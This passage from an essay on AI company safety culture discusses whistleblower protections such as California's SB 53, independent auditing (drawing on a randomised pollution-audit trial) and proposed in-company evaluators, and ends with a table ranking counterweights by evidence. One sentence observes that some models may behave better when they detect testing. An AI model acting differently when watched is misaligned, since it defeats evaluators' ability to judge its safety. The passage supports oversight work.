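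However, fraud is easier to prove than danger. An invoice is already false when someone sends it, but an engineer who warns that a test could escape containment is making a prediction. If the company prevents the escape by acting on her warning, nobody can show that she was right.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, forbids large AI developers from retaliating against certain employees who report catastrophic dangers. It also requires developers to let employees report concerns anonymously and to keep the person reporting informed about the response. The law defines a catastrophe roughly as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. It mainly protects staff whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so a billing engineer who objected to a colleague's reckless agent would probably need some other protection.

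Legal protection can also come too late, as OceanGate's director of marine operations found when he complained to a federal agency. A court could take years to settle a dispute like the one over the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026.

Some AI researchers are better protected because other companies want to hire them. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) relays an Axios report that leading researchers have unusual influence over their employers and criticise them in public. Competition for staff has pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. In this way, rivalry between companies may strengthen scrutiny. It offers less protection to contractors and junior engineers, who may be the first to see something wrong.

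### Inspectors the company doesn't choose

Outside evaluators have no job at the company to lose, but they may want it to hire them again. A randomised experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how much this can matter. Factories there had to commission pollution audits, and each chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher.

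For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had someone else repeat some of the measurements. Auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. More importantly, the factories also reduced their pollution.

This is stronger evidence than any available on AI companies, but the auditors had an easier job because they could measure the dust from a chimney and compare it with a legal limit. There is no agreed way to measure whether a model is safe, and some models may behave better when they detect that they are being tested.

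AI companies still mostly choose who evaluates them and what those people may see, as OpenAI did when it limited the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack to a single week. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei has proposed laws requiring outside testing and audits, along with evaluators who work inside companies with access similar to an employee's. Those evaluators could directly observe whether staff skip reviews during hack week, which almost no researcher has yet been able to do. They might also adopt the culture they are supposed to monitor, so it would matter who pays them and who can remove them.

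### Matching counterweights to the claim

The table below lists the counterweights from the strongest evidence to the weakest. The last column shows which of the claim's four links each one addresses. The fourth link covers rival explanations, so it includes counterweights that help people resist pressure from speed, money or competition.

| Counterweight | Evidence of an effect | Has it held under pressure? | What it addresses |
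|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors with independent pay | Strong, from a randomised trial of pollution audits | Yes in the trial; untested at AI companies | Speed, money and competition |
| Checklists | Strong where teams use them; no clear effect across Ontario | Partly: they can turn into box-ticking | Lower perceived stakes leading to less checking |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | Moderate for rewards, from a comparison of industries; weak for legal protection | Often not: many whistleblowers say they suffered for it | Speed, money and competition |
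| Confidential incident reporting | Moderate: 50 years of use, but no controlled estimate | Yes, in aviation | Play lowering perceived stakes; bad habits lasting |
| Thresholds set in advance | Weak: a few company decisions | Mixed: OpenAI slowed down, Anthropic dropped its promise | Less checking; speed, money and competition |
| Funds withheld until review | Weak: researchers' own opinions | Little pressure so far | Play lowering perceived stakes; less checking |
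| Error budgets | Weak: accounts from companies that use them | Usually, though managers can overrule them | Less checking; speed, money and competition |
| Voluntary delays | Weak: one forecast of a modest effect on timing; no evidence on safety | Too early to tell | Speed, money and competition |
| Pausing by default after an alarm | None published | Unknown | Less checking; prototypes left running |
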